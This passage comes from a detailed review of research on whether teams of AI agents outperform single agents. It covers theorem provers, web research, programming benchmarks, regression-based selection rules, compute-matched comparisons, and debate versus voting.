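Cai and colleagues tested a remedy that starts four new agents at intervals, each with the leading agent's files but none of its conversation. The agent that reaches the highest score then continues alone. With the same amount of computing, this method beat both a single long run and the best of four separate runs. Clearing the conversation without adding agents gave part of the benefit. It raised the average score on 11 tasks from 0.45 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the full method reached 0.71. Some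 of the apparent advantage of having more agents may therefore come from a fresh start, which a single agent can also have.

### A prover organised in phases

Agents that communicate with each other can all converge on the same idea. Suppose four agents are trying to prove a theorem, and one soon reports that induction looks promising. The other three read the message and help with the induction. If it fails at the last step, all four have worked on the same failed proof. Had they worked separately, one might have tried a different method, but the others would not have checked its proof.

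In *The New Science of Managing Agents*, Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026), from Northeastern University and Stanford, tried to get the benefits of both. They built a prover that explores alternative lines of reasoning and has a team check each promising answer. This keeps the agents from all adopting an early idea before they have explored the alternatives. It also uses cooperation for checking, where it is most useful, because an agent that has just written a proof still has in its context the reasoning that made a faulty step look sound. A checker that starts with only the proof is more likely to notice the fault.

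OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was tested on 23 of the hardest problems in ArXivMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems. Independent agents solved 35 per cent, a team of four solved 57 per cent, and the phased organisation solved 78 per cent. If each problem counts once, these shares equal 8, 13 and 18 problems.

With so few problems, the gain from 8 to 13 could still be luck. Suppose the team of four solved every problem that the independent agents solved, plus five more. If the two set-ups were equally good, all five differences would favour the same set-up about one time in 16. For the ten extra problems that the phased organisation solved, the corresponding chance is about one in 500. The evidence that phases help is therefore much stronger than the evidence that an ordinary team of four helps.

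It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the organisation. A system that explores several approaches and then has a team check each candidate will normally use more tokens than an agent that makes one attempt. Because the three solve rates don't compare equal token budgets, they can't show whether independent agents would have solved as many problems with the same number of tokens spread over more attempts. They do show that GPT-6.1 Sol could solve most of these problems under some arrangement, although it solved only about a third as independent agents.

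The benefit of a team of checkers is also limited, because copies of one model tend to share its flaws when checking a proof, as they do when voting. Lattimer and colleagues point out that agents also often agree with what they are told even when it is wrong, so a second checker may accept the first one's verdict.

### One group of ten, or several teams

Lattimer and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of organisation by arranging the same ten agents either as one group or as separate teams in an environment called ProgramLab. The better structure depended on the task and scored up to 13 points higher. Since the number of agents stayed the same, team size can't explain the difference. The two structures may still have used different amounts of computing, because each agent in a single group has more teammates to read and answer.

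The result fits contingency theory in management research, which holds that no structure is best for every kind of work. This is inconvenient for developers, because a team structure that did well on one task may do worse than the alternative on the next. Likewise, a poor result for one team on one task is weak evidence about teams in general.

Mollick, who teaches management, doubts that people will need to work out these structures for much longer. *The Dot and the Swarm* (Mollick, 2026) argues that organising work is another skill AI systems can learn. Mollick had expected that groups of agents would have to be built carefully, much like a company, and now calls that expectation a mistake. People used to write elaborate chains of prompts to lead models through the steps of a task, until newer models became better at planning those steps themselves.

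The gap between 57 and 78 per cent suggests that a recent model can still gain a lot from an organisation that people designed, though Mollick may turn out to be right. A fair test would give GPT-6.1 Sol the same problems and number of tokens, and let it organise the work itself.

### Hundreds of proofs from single prompts

OpenAI has worked on mathematics both with very large teams of agents and with very little organisation. Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, mentions a run in which OpenAI set about 10,000 agents to work on one problem. According to noze's *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work*, the problem concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and the agents exchanged intermediate results in an arrangement OpenAI had designed beforehand.

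OpenAI used a much simpler procedure to produce the manuscripts it released on 6 October 2026. According to *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems, mostly with a single prompt for each. The model produced results on 372 of them, about 9 per cent. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27 per cent. For 42 per cent there is a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs.

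Only 78 of the results are counterexamples, which disprove a general statement by showing one case where it fails. Most of the others prove or disprove a general statement by argument. The single-prompt procedure could therefore do more than search through examples until one worked.

Each result took on average about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate at 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000. That is too few tokens for another team of 10,000 agents, since even the upper estimate would give each agent only 2,000, about enough to read the problem and write a page. But the upper estimate would give ten agents 2 million tokens each, so the budget does not rule out a small team. The single prompt does not rule one out either, because a model that can start subagents may do so without further instructions.

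OpenAI did not give the same problems to a single agent and a team with the same amount of computing, so its release can't show which is better at mathematics. The release shows that a model can solve many research problems without a large team or a procedure tailored to each one. It leaves open how many of the other 3,600 or so problems a team organised in phases would have solved.

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas and colleagues, 2026) offers a more direct comparison. The most capable system in the study solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, at a few hundred dollars per problem. A basic agent that only alternates between writing a proof and having Lean check it solved the same 9 problems, but cost more on the hardest ones.

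Lean probably helps to explain why such a simple loop did about as well as the more elaborate system. It finds every invalid step, including those a second copy of the model would miss because it has the same blind spots as the first, so the agent doesn't need a team of checkers. On the hardest problems, though, the elaborate system reached a proof for less money. On BrowseComp, Anthropic's teams gave better answers than one agent but cost more.

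## A controlled comparison of 260 agent set-ups

The tests on web research and mathematics used different models, harnesses and budgets, so they can't show how far a team's success depends on the kind of task. Kim and colleagues, at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran a single agent and four kinds of team on the same tests, with the same tools and instructions. A set-up is one combination of a model, an arrangement of agents and a test. The first version, from December 2025, had 180 set-ups, and the published version has 260.

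### The definition in symbols

Kim and colleagues write an agent system as *S* = (*A*, *E*, *C*, *Ω*).

*A* is the set of agents, with one member in a single-agent system and more in a team. *E* is the environment the agents act on, such as a website or a folder of code. *C* is the communication pattern, a list of the pairs of agents that can exchange messages. The list is empty for independent copies and contains every pair for peers.

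The coordination policy, *Ω*, determines how the team combines its results, whether a coordinator can overrule a subagent, whether agents keep their memory between rounds, and when the work stops. Two teams with the same communication pattern can therefore behave differently, for example if one coordinator takes a majority vote and the other can overrule every subagent.

Each agent also has four parts: a language model (*Φ*), the actions its tools allow (𝒜), a memory (*M*) and a decision function (*π*) that turns the history of the work into the next action. In practice the language model does the deciding. One round of the loop looks like this:

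*αₜ* = *π*(*hₜ*), *oₜ* = *E*(*αₜ*), *hₜ₊₁* = *hₜ* followed by (*αₜ*, *oₜ*)

Here *h* is the history, *α* is the action and *o* is the result returned. Each agent in a team has its own *h*, so an agent can learn what another has seen only through a message along a link in *C* or a change in *E*.

### Six tests and nine models

A test qualified if it required several rounds of action, left out some necessary information at the start, and rewarded changing strategy along the way. Finance-Agent has 50 questions of the kind an entry-level analyst answers. BrowseComp-Plus has 100 web research questions, Workbench has 100 office tasks involving e-mail, calendars and customer records, and PlanCraft has 100 tasks that involve making an object in the game Minecraft.

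Nine models in five arrangements on these four tests make 180 set-ups. The models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, range from small ones such as GPT-5 nano to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All date from 2025 or earlier. The other 80 set-ups come from two programming tests, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, with 20 tasks each. Most teams had three working agents, plus a coordinator where the arrangement included one.

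The amount of computation was harder to hold constant than tools and instructions. Kim and colleagues report that every arrangement had the same average budget, about 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, and the same limit on total steps. But the settings they list allowed a single agent 10 steps and a team of three peers 27, with each peer taking three steps in each of three rounds. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, found no description of the software enforcing a token limit during a run.

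The results also suggest that teams used more tokens. On the first four tests, single agents succeeded 46.6 per cent of the time and teams with a coordinator 46.3 per cent, but the single agents' success per token was 3.1 times as high. The difference in token use makes the teams' losses more convincing and their gains less so.

### Financial analysis and planning

These are the success rates on the first four tests, averaged over the nine models. The rounded figures for independent copies are calculated from the relative changes that Kim and colleagues report.

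| Test | One agent | Coordinator | Peers | Independent copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% | about 55% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% | about 21% |
| Workbench | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% | about 56% |
| PlanCraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% | 17.0% |

The study mostly gives the change in score as a percentage of the single agent's score. On Finance-Agent, a team with a coordinator scored 63.1 per cent and the single agent 34.9 per cent, a relative gain of 80.8 per cent. The gain is 28.2 percentage points, or about 14 more correct answers out of 50. On PlanCraft, independent copies scored 39.8 points below the single agent, a relative loss of 70.0 per cent. The loss on PlanCraft was larger in points than the gain on Finance-Agent, but smaller in relative terms because the single agent started from a higher score.

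The best result on web research was a relative gain of 9.2 per cent for peers. This is only 2.9 percentage points, or about three more correct answers in 100, and could be due to chance.

Financial questions split well because one agent can study a company's revenue, a second its costs and a third its competitors, without waiting for one another. In PlanCraft, however, every step changes the inventory on which the next step depends, so an agent that works from another's summary may plan to use a log that has already been made into planks. Kim and colleagues also think that tracking the inventory uses most of an agent's tokens, so messages between agents leave too few for planning.

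Finance-Agent and PlanCraft have almost the same complexity score, 0.407 and 0.419 on a scale from 0 to 1, so complexity alone can't explain why teams did so well on one and so badly on the other. However, the score is partly based on how much teams had lost on the test, so it isn't independent evidence of when they will lose.

The four tests also do not fully separate the effect of splitting a task from the effect of difficulty. The single agent was weak on Finance-Agent and stronger on PlanCraft, so these two results fit equally well with a rule that teams help weak agents. Testing a decomposable task with a high single-agent baseline and a sequential task with a low one would distinguish between the two explanations.

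### The penalty on tool-heavy work

Kim and colleagues argue that teams also lose more on tasks with many tools, because messages use up tokens that each agent needs to use them. The raw results support this only weakly. On Workbench, which has 16 tools, the most of any test, the peers did 3.5 points better than one agent and the coordinator did 0.8 points worse.

The stronger claim comes from a regression, a statistical model that predicts a set-up's success rate from properties of the model, the task and the team. Two of its measures describe the extra work of coordination. Overhead is the percentage by which a team's number of turns exceeds a single agent's. Single agents averaged 7.2 turns and teams with a coordinator 27.7, so the overhead was (27.7 − 7.2) / 7.2, or 285 per cent. Efficiency is the success rate divided by the number of turns relative to a single agent. It was 0.466 for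 a single agent and 0.120 for a team with a coordinator.

In the December version, efficiency had the strongest interaction with the number of tools (a coefficient of −0.330). The negative sign means efficiency helps less when there are more tools. Since single agents are the most efficient, this term would reduce their advantage on tool-heavy work. The interaction between overhead and tools (−0.141) fits the argument better, because it means a team's extra turns hurt performance more as the number of tools grows.

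### What the 17.2 measures

Kim and colleagues measured error amplification by dividing each team's error rate by the single agent's. The ratio was 17.2 for independent copies, 7.8 for peers, 5.1 for mixed systems and 4.4 for teams with a coordinator.

According to the revised version, these figures count errors in execution traces, the records of what the agents wrote and did. They can't be rates of failed tasks, because single agents failed 53.4 per cent of the tasks, so a team that failed every one would have failed only 1.9 times as many tasks as a single agent. Based on the success rates, the ratio for failed tasks is about 1.2 for independent copies and 1.0 for teams with a coordinator.

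In a summary for Google in January 2026, Kim and colleagues described error amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. With independent agents, a mistake gets there because the last step joins their reports without comparing them. Kim and colleagues wrote that errors "cascaded unchecked" among these agents, but a mistake can't spread from one to the next because the agents never read each other's work.

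A coordinator reads the agents' reports before combining them. Agents failed to use something already established in 15.8 to 25.2 per cent of cases when they worked alone, and in 8.3 per cent under a coordinator. Coordination also caused errors, such as misread messages and clashes over who does what. These occurred in 1.8 per cent of cases with a coordinator and 12.4 per cent in mixed systems, which have the most complicated rules.

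On another measure in the same study, teams whose members checked each other made 22.7 per cent fewer factual errors than a single agent, while independent copies made 4.6 per cent more. The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 are therefore useful for ranking the arrangements, but they don't measure how much more often a team will give a wrong answer.

### Where 45 per cent comes from

The regression has a term for the number of agents, *n*, and another that multiplies it by the single agent's baseline score, *P*. Together they contribute

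log(1 + *n*) × (0.063 − 0.408 × *P*)

to the predicted success rate in the December version. More agents raise the prediction as long as the bracket is positive, and it reaches zero when *P* is 0.063 / 0.408, or 0.154. The unit is standard deviations above the average baseline, and Kim and colleagues convert the result to about 45 per cent. The conversion can only be rough, since single agents averaged 46.6 per cent on the four tests and a point above the average should be higher than that. It would make little sense to treat a baseline of 43 per cent differently from one of 48.

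Because the formula is linear, the predicted effect of adding agents grows in proportion to the baseline's distance from the 45 per cent threshold. A baseline of 30 per cent is 15 points below the threshold and one of 70 per cent is 25 points above it, so the predicted harm at 70 per cent is about 1.7 times the predicted benefit at 30 per cent.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, uses a simple model to show why there might be a threshold. In each round of discussion between agents, a share *r* of the wrong answers become right and a share *b* of the right answers become wrong. If the agents start with an accuracy of *p*, the first round changes it by *r*(1 − *p*) − *bp*, which is zero when *p* equals *r* / (*r* + *b*). Accuracy rises if *p* is below this threshold and falls if it is above, because weaker agents have more wrong answers to correct and fewer right ones to lose.

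The same arithmetic applies to a team's final answers. Suppose a team completes 18 per cent of the tasks a single agent would fail, but fails 22 per cent of those the single agent would complete. The threshold is then 45 per cent. If the single agent completes 30 tasks out of 100, the team gains 12.6 and loses 6.6, finishing with 36. If the single agent completes 70, the team gains 5.4 and loses 15.4, finishing with 60.

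On Terminal-Bench, a programming test, GPT-5 alone solved 30 per cent of the tasks, and its four teams solved between 45 and 50 per cent. GPT-5 mini alone also solved 30 per cent, but its teams solved between 15 and 45 per cent. On SWE-bench Verified, another programming test, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each solved 70 per cent alone. Gemini's teams solved between 45 and 60 per cent, and Claude's between 30 and 55 per cent. Each score is based on 20 tasks, so one task changes it by 5 percentage points, and a typical score is uncertain by about 20 points in either direction.

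### How well the rule predicts

Kim and colleagues checked the 45 per cent threshold on 16 pairings of a model with a programming test, using the highest-scoring of the four teams for each. The threshold correctly predicted whether the team would do better than the single agent in 15 of them (94 per cent). Their full table has 18 pairings. The best team beat the single agent in all nine with a baseline below 45 per cent. In the nine with a baseline at or above 45 per cent, the best team lost seven times, tied once and won once.

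Choosing the best of four team arrangements after seeing the results favours the teams, especially when luck can easily move a score by 10 points. A developer has to choose an arrangement before knowing which will do best. The team with a coordinator, taken alone, won five of the nine pairs with baselines below 45 per cent, tied two and lost two. It lost all nine pairs with baselines at or above 45 per cent. The evidence against using teams at high baselines is therefore stronger than the evidence that they help at low ones.

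Yang and Shi identify another problem, which affects any comparison between a team's gain and the single agent's score. Suppose one agent and a team would each solve half of all tasks in the long run. If the agent happens to solve 12 of 20 test tasks, it scores above the threshold and the team seems to do worse, but if it happens to solve 8, it scores below the threshold and the team seems to help. This luck alone would make the rule appear to work.

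In the 18 pairs, the best team's gain falls by about 0.4 points for each additional point in the baseline score. With 20 tasks per score, chance variation in the baselines would produce a fall of at most about 0.2 points, so chance probably explains only part of the pattern.

### From universal equation to selection rule

The December version called its regression "the first universal equation for agentic systems". The 2026 version, published in Nature Machine Intelligence under the new title *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, describes the threshold as "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle". Between the two versions, Kim, Gu and colleagues added the two programming tests and stricter statistical checks.

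| | December 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Set-ups | 180 | 260 |
| Tests | 4 | 6 |
| Share of variation explained in held-out data | 51.3% | 37.3%, or 41.3% with another measure of capability |
| Baseline × number of agents | −0.408 (*p* < 0.001) | −0.236 (*p* = 0.105 in the stricter check) |
| Efficiency × tools | −0.330 (*p* < 0.001) | *p* = 0.205 in the stricter check |
| Error amplification × tools | −0.097 (*p* = 0.007) | 0.022 (*p* = 0.332) |

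The *p*-value is the probability of finding an effect at least this strong if there were none. The stricter check accounts for the 260 set-ups coming from only six tests. Results on the same test tend to be similar, so the 260 results provide less evidence than 260 unrelated ones would.

The last three rows matter most. The threshold comes from the interaction between the baseline and the number of agents, and that interaction no longer passes the stricter check. Kim and colleagues still call the threshold their most robust finding because the baseline alone passes (*p* = 0.004). But Yang and Shi point out that the regression predicts a system's performance, not a team's gain over one agent, and that the baseline's coefficient is positive. A positive coefficient means that teams do better where single agents also do better, which would be true even without a threshold.

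The equation also did poorly at predicting the best arrangement for newer models. On BrowseComp-Plus, it predicted that a mixed system would do best for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, but a coordinator or a group of peers did best each time. Kim and colleagues report that it finds the best arrangement in 87 per cent of held-out cases, but those cases come from tests that were also used to fit it. The simple threshold did better on the same three models. The two Gemini models had baselines of 36 and 34 per cent, and each gained 14 points with its best team. GPT-5.2 had a baseline of exactly 45 per cent and gained 3 points.

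The emphasis also changed. In January 2026, Kim and colleagues concluded that "smarter models don't replace the need for multi-agent systems, they accelerate it", provided the architecture is right. The title of the journal version suggests nearly the opposite.

### Low baselines without a gain

Yang and Shi tested the rule on customer service, where an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a database. They compared one agent with a team of three: a coordinator that spoke to the customer, an agent that used the database, and an adviser on company policy. The team could use up to four times as many output tokens as the single agent needed in a fairly long conversation.

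Two combinations of a model and a type of customer service had single-agent baselines clearly below 45 per cent, so the rule predicted that a team would do better. The team scored lower in both, with 19.3 per cent against 32.7 for the single agent using GPT-5 nano, and 12.0 per cent against 34.0 using Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The team did no better at high baselines. Across the 13 combinations that passed the basic checks, it scored lower than the single agent in 12 and tied in one. With no token limit, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

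However, the team's coordinator could not see the descriptions of the database tools, and when it ordered changes to records, the database agent carried out only a quarter of those orders exactly as written. A better-designed team might have done much better. Still, the result shows that a team is not always worthwhile when a single agent performs poorly.

### Gains above 80 per cent

The rule has also failed at high baselines. In R&D World's table of results from Anthropic, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 had baselines of 84.3 and 88.0 per cent on BrowseComp, and both improved with subagents, Mythos 5 to 93.3 per cent. The team in the earlier example, which turned 18 per cent of failures into successes and 22 per cent of successes into failures, would have lowered Mythos 5's score to about 71 per cent.

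The most likely explanation is that this team spoils very few correct answers. If it spoiled none, it must have rescued 44 per cent of the questions that the single agent got wrong. If it spoiled 1 per cent, it must have rescued about 52 per cent, and its threshold would be 98 per cent. On this view, the 45 per cent threshold reflects how often the teams in the study rescued and spoiled answers, so a team with a better model or better organisation will have a different threshold.

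The two studies also gave their agents very different token budgets. Mythos 5 could use up to 10 million tokens on a question when it worked alone, roughly 2,000 times the average reasoning budget in the study by Kim and colleagues, though the two figures don't count tokens in the same way. A message between agents uses a far larger share of a budget of a few thousand tokens than of one in the millions. The best Mythos 5 team had no fixed limit on its total tokens, so extra computing may also account for part of its gain.

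The kind of task can't explain the conflict by itself, since BrowseComp-Plus also tests web research. The peers gained only 2.9 points on it from a baseline of 31.8 per cent, while Mythos 5 gained 5.3 points from a baseline of 88.0 per cent, which left much less room to improve.

How agents share information may also matter. In Kim and colleagues' study, the number of turns grew much faster than the number of agents. Their formula, 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724, predicts 157 turns for a team of ten, about 22 times as many as a single agent took. They tested teams of up to nine with two Gemini models, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) reports gains up to 128 agents and attributes the earlier losses to agents reading without limit. In its system, agents publish messages in a shared store and cite the ones they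 find useful, which helps other agents choose what to read. No one assigns the agents jobs, and they don't have to wait for each other.

*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion from theory. As a hierarchy of agents approaches its saturation point, adding agents or layers helps very little, and further improvement depends on changing the conditions under which the agents work together. A developer can therefore learn more by trying one agent and the intended team on a sample of real tasks, and counting the answers the team rescues and spoils, than by checking whether the single agent scores above 45 per cent.

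## Tests that give one agent and a team the same computing budget

In many earlier comparisons, the team used more tokens than the single agent. Researchers have therefore given both the same computing budget to test whether teams do better because they cooperate or because they use more computing.

### A message and the context behind it

Tran and Kiela, of Stanford University, argue that on equal terms a single agent should do at least as well as a team. The argument in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) starts from what the agents know. Let *Y* be the correct answer and *C* the full context of a single agent, including the question, any documents and its reasoning so far. Let *M* be the messages that agents in a team pass on. They write these messages from the context and nothing else, so *M* = *g*(*C*), where *g* stands for whatever procedure turns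 a context into messages. Anything *M* reveals about the answer must then already be in *C*. Information theory calls this the data processing inequality:

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

*I*(*Y*; *C*), the mutual information between the answer *Y* and the context *C*, is the number of bits by which knowing *C* reduces uncertainty about *Y*. *I*(*Y*; *M*) is the mutual information between the answer and the messages *M*.

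Suppose someone asks where a film's director was born, and four cities are equally likely. The uncertainty is 2 bits, because two yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the city. One document names the director as Claire Moreau. Another gives the birthplaces of four directors, two of whom have the surname Moreau. An agent with both documents can look up the answer, so *I*(*Y*; *C*) is 2 bits. In a team, one agent reads the first document and sends the summary "the director's surname is Moreau" to a second agent, which has the other document. Two cities remain possible, so *I*(*Y*; *M*) is only 1 bit and the second agent can't be right more than half the time.

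Tran and Kiela point out that a single agent could always imitate the team by writing the same summary, ignoring everything else, and answering as the second agent would. Its lowest achievable error rate therefore can't be higher than the team's. The two rates can be equal, though, as they would have been here if the summary had included the director's first name.

### When the two conditions fail

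The inequality compares the best possible use of the context with the best possible use of the messages. Real models achieve neither, so Tran and Kiela add the conditions that both systems have the same budget of thinking tokens and that the single agent uses its context perfectly.

If the budgets differ, the team may do better because it computes more. A 600-digit number contains all the information about its prime factors, but finding them takes a lot of computing. Likewise, a team can work out an answer that a single agent had all the information for but lacked the tokens to reach. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi adds that information theory alone doesn't settle which system does better with the same number of tokens, because it describes an ideal reader, not a model with limited computing, so experiments are needed.

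If the single agent overlooks part of its context, the inequality no longer guarantees that it does at least as well as the team. The team's messages can't contain more information than the full context, but they may contain more than the single agent takes in. Suppose the documents about the film are so long that a single agent misses the director's name in a share *x* of cases and then guesses among the four cities. It is right in a share 1 − 0.75*x* of cases. Once *x* exceeds two thirds, it does worse than the team's 50 per cent, provided that the team's agents, who have less to read, miss nothing.

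### Six budgets and five kinds of team

Tran and Kiela tested the argument on FRAMES and MuSiQue, two sets of questions that require combining several facts. They used Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with budgets from 100 to 10,000 thinking tokens. Thinking tokens cover a model's reasoning but not the prompt or the final answer.

The main team worked in sequence. A planner split the question into steps, one agent worked on each step, and a last agent put together the answer. In the other teams, agents worked on subtasks in parallel, took roles such as fact finder and sceptic, debated in pairs, or answered independently and had a judge choose among their answers (an ensemble). These are the percentages of correct answers, averaged over the four models and two tests.

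| Budget | One agent | Sequential | Subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 39.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

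With a budget of 100 tokens, most teams did better than the single agent, but Tran and Kiela discount this because no system could reason usefully with so few tokens. At every budget from 500 tokens up, the single agent had the highest average. Its lead over the best team was 3.0 points at 1,000 tokens and only 0.3 at 10,000. However, the budget was an upper limit, and systems could use less. At the 10,000 limit, where the teams almost caught up, they used several times as many thinking tokens as the single agent: on MuSiQue, Qwen3 used about 1,460 as a single agent, 4,470 in a debate and 6,230 in an ensemble.

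Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model, was a partial exception. With 5,000 tokens on MuSiQue, it scored 47.0 per cent in a debate and 41.9 per cent alone. The single agent reached 45.5 per cent only when its prompt told it to compare several interpretations of the question before answering. Tran and Kiela reasonably count this version as a single-agent system too, but the plain single agent did not always match the best team.

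With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a budget of 1,000 tokens, the sequential team solved 72 of the MuSiQue questions that the single agent missed (9 per cent) and missed 124 of those that the single agent solved (32 per cent). The team's reasoning contained about twice as many names of people, places and other things as the single agent's, and it often drifted from the question. In 23 of the 124 cases, the correct answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final answer.

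To test the condition about context, Tran and Kiela damaged Qwen3's reasoning before it gave its answer. When they replaced 30 per cent of the tokens with random ones, the single agent scored 24.3 per cent and the sequential team 21.7. With 70 per cent replaced, the team scored 22.5 per cent and the single agent 20.0. Adding up to 30 irrelevant sentences never put the team ahead. The team can therefore overtake the single agent, as predicted, but only after damage far cruder than a working agent is likely to meet.

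### Budgets that do not bind

Equal budgets are hard to enforce through a commercial interface. Google's documentation describes Gemini's thinking budget as a guide, not a hard limit. When Tran and Kiela requested 100 tokens per question on FRAMES, the reported usage for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 84 tokens as a single agent and 281 as a sequential team. The team scored 65.4 per cent and the single agent 36.8 per cent, the team's largest win in the study, but the team used more than three times as many thinking tokens.

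The reported counts are also hard to check. With a budget of 10,000 tokens, the reported thinking for Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 1,687 tokens, but the reasoning it returned came to about 359. The interface may show only part of the reasoning, so an outsider can't tell whether the count is wrong. The visible reasoning also stopped growing once the budget reached about 1,000 tokens. A team can return more because each of its calls produces a new block of reasoning. At a budget of 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro returned about 390 tokens of reasoning as a single agent and 693 as a sequential team.

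A researcher who sets the same budget for a single agent and a team may therefore give the team more computing without noticing. The results from Qwen3 and DeepSeek are more reliable because their token counts stayed within the limits. With 10,000 tokens, DeepSeek's single agent scored 41.7 per cent on MuSiQue and its best team scored 36.0 per cent.

### Debate and mixture-of-agents against a vote

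Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion a month later in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*. They compared two kinds of team with self-consistency, a method that asks one model the same question several times independently and takes the most common answer. In a debate, several agents answer, read one another's answers and revise their own over a fixed number of rounds. In a mixture-of-agents, several copies of a model propose answers, further layers of copies read and improve them, and a final copy merges them into one.

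Llama 3.1 70B answered 64.3 per cent of 1,000 multiple-choice questions correctly in a single pass. With up to about 20 times as much computing, self-consistency reached 68.7 per cent, and the two team methods, debate and mixture-of-agents, reached 70.0 and 71.4. The teams therefore beat self-consistency by 1.3 and 2.7 points, but each score is uncertain by about 3 points either way. Wunderlich and colleagues tried many combinations of agents and rounds and compared the best result for each method, which favours methods with more combinations to choose from. They argue that the pattern is still convincing because it recurs with similar set-ups, a second test and a smaller model.

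The result depends partly on how researchers measure computing. Wunderlich and colleagues used estimated running time, which favors debate because debaters spend many tokens reading each other's answers, and a model can read a token much faster than it can write one. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, compared a debate between three agents over three rounds with a vote over nine independent answers, using 23 small models. The models wrote almost the same number of tokens under both methods, but debate used 3.4 times as many when the tokens they read were also counted. Debate beat a single answer by 3.3 to 6.6 points on three tests. It had no advantage over the vote on two of these tests and scored 2.3 points lower on the third. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found that debate was only slightly better than voting on average.

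The Stanford and Göttingen results conflict less than they seem to, because the two studies used different kinds of model as the single agent. Tran and Kiela used models that can use a larger computing budget to reason for longer. Wunderlich and colleagues used Llama 3.1, which was not trained to do this and did worse when it criticised and revised its own answer than when it answered in a single pass. For such a model, reading other copies' answers may be one of the few ways to benefit from more computing.

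### More agents, more samples or more thinking

PACE, a method by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, divides a team's advantage over a single pass into three parts. The first is the gain from taking a vote among as many independent answers as the team has agents. The second is the further gain from adding answers to the vote until it uses as many tokens as the team. The third is the remaining advantage, and only this part counts as the effect of coordination.

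A study by Choi, Zhu and Li of debates between five agents shows why the computing budget matters. A single answer was right 67.0 per cent of the time and the debate 71.5 per cent, an apparent gain of 4.5 points. But a vote over the five agents' opening answers, given before they read each other's, was right 74.7 per cent of the time. The discussion therefore used more computing and lowered accuracy by about 3 points.

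Under PACE, a team is credited with a gain only if it beat a system that used at least as much computing. A gain is ruled out if a system that used no more computing than the team did equally well or better. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied this rule to 516 team configurations from nine published studies, including those by Tran and Kiela and by Kim and colleagues. A gain was ruled out in 356 configurations and credited in 51, and the data were inconclusive in the other 109. Teams scored 4.2 points lower on average than repeated sampling or a system with a matched budget. Teams beat a single pass in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those they had no advantage over repeated sampling.

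Sajjadi Mohammadabadi acknowledges that the selection leans towards sceptical studies. Six of the nine set out to audit claims about teams, the first five were not found through a systematic search, and one study supplied 180 of the 516 configurations. The averages therefore can't show how often teams help in general. Only two of the studies matched a resource such as tokens or rounds, and in those, teams trailed single agents by an average of just 1.2 points.

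How teams are classified also affects the result. PACE treats Tran and Kiela's sequential team as one agent thinking for longer, because its steps form a single line of work. With that team excluded, the average difference PACE takes from their study is +0.2 points instead of −0.7. The +0.2 depends heavily on the 100-token runs, since every kind of team averaged below the single agent at all the larger budgets.

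Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran an experiment in which agents had different facts, so messages between them could add information. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B had to choose among four candidates. All five saw clues favouring a wrong candidate, and each also saw two of the six clues favouring the right one. A debate found the right candidate 18.2 per cent of the time. A vote over 30 separate answers, which used almost the same number of tokens, found the right candidate 1.0 per cent of the time.

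The exchange of clues may not explain this gain, because agents that received messages about unrelated questions scored 24.8 per cent, about the same as the 25 per cent expected from blind guessing. One agent with all the clues scored 92.5 per cent and used about a thirtieth of the debate's tokens. When the facts fit easily into one context, dividing them among agents gives the team an extra problem to solve.

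### Splitting a proof among agents

*WybeCoder* (Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues, 2026) tested teams on programs that must come with a machine-checked proof of correctness. The single agent writes the program and the proof, receives error messages from the proof checker, Lean, and tries again. In the team, one agent writes the program and its invariants, which are statements that must stay true each time a loop repeats. Software turns these into separate proof tasks and solves the easy ones, and subagents work on the rest in parallel. A subagent that judges its task unprovable can ask for a change to the program. If the program changes, the team tries to reuse its finished proofs.

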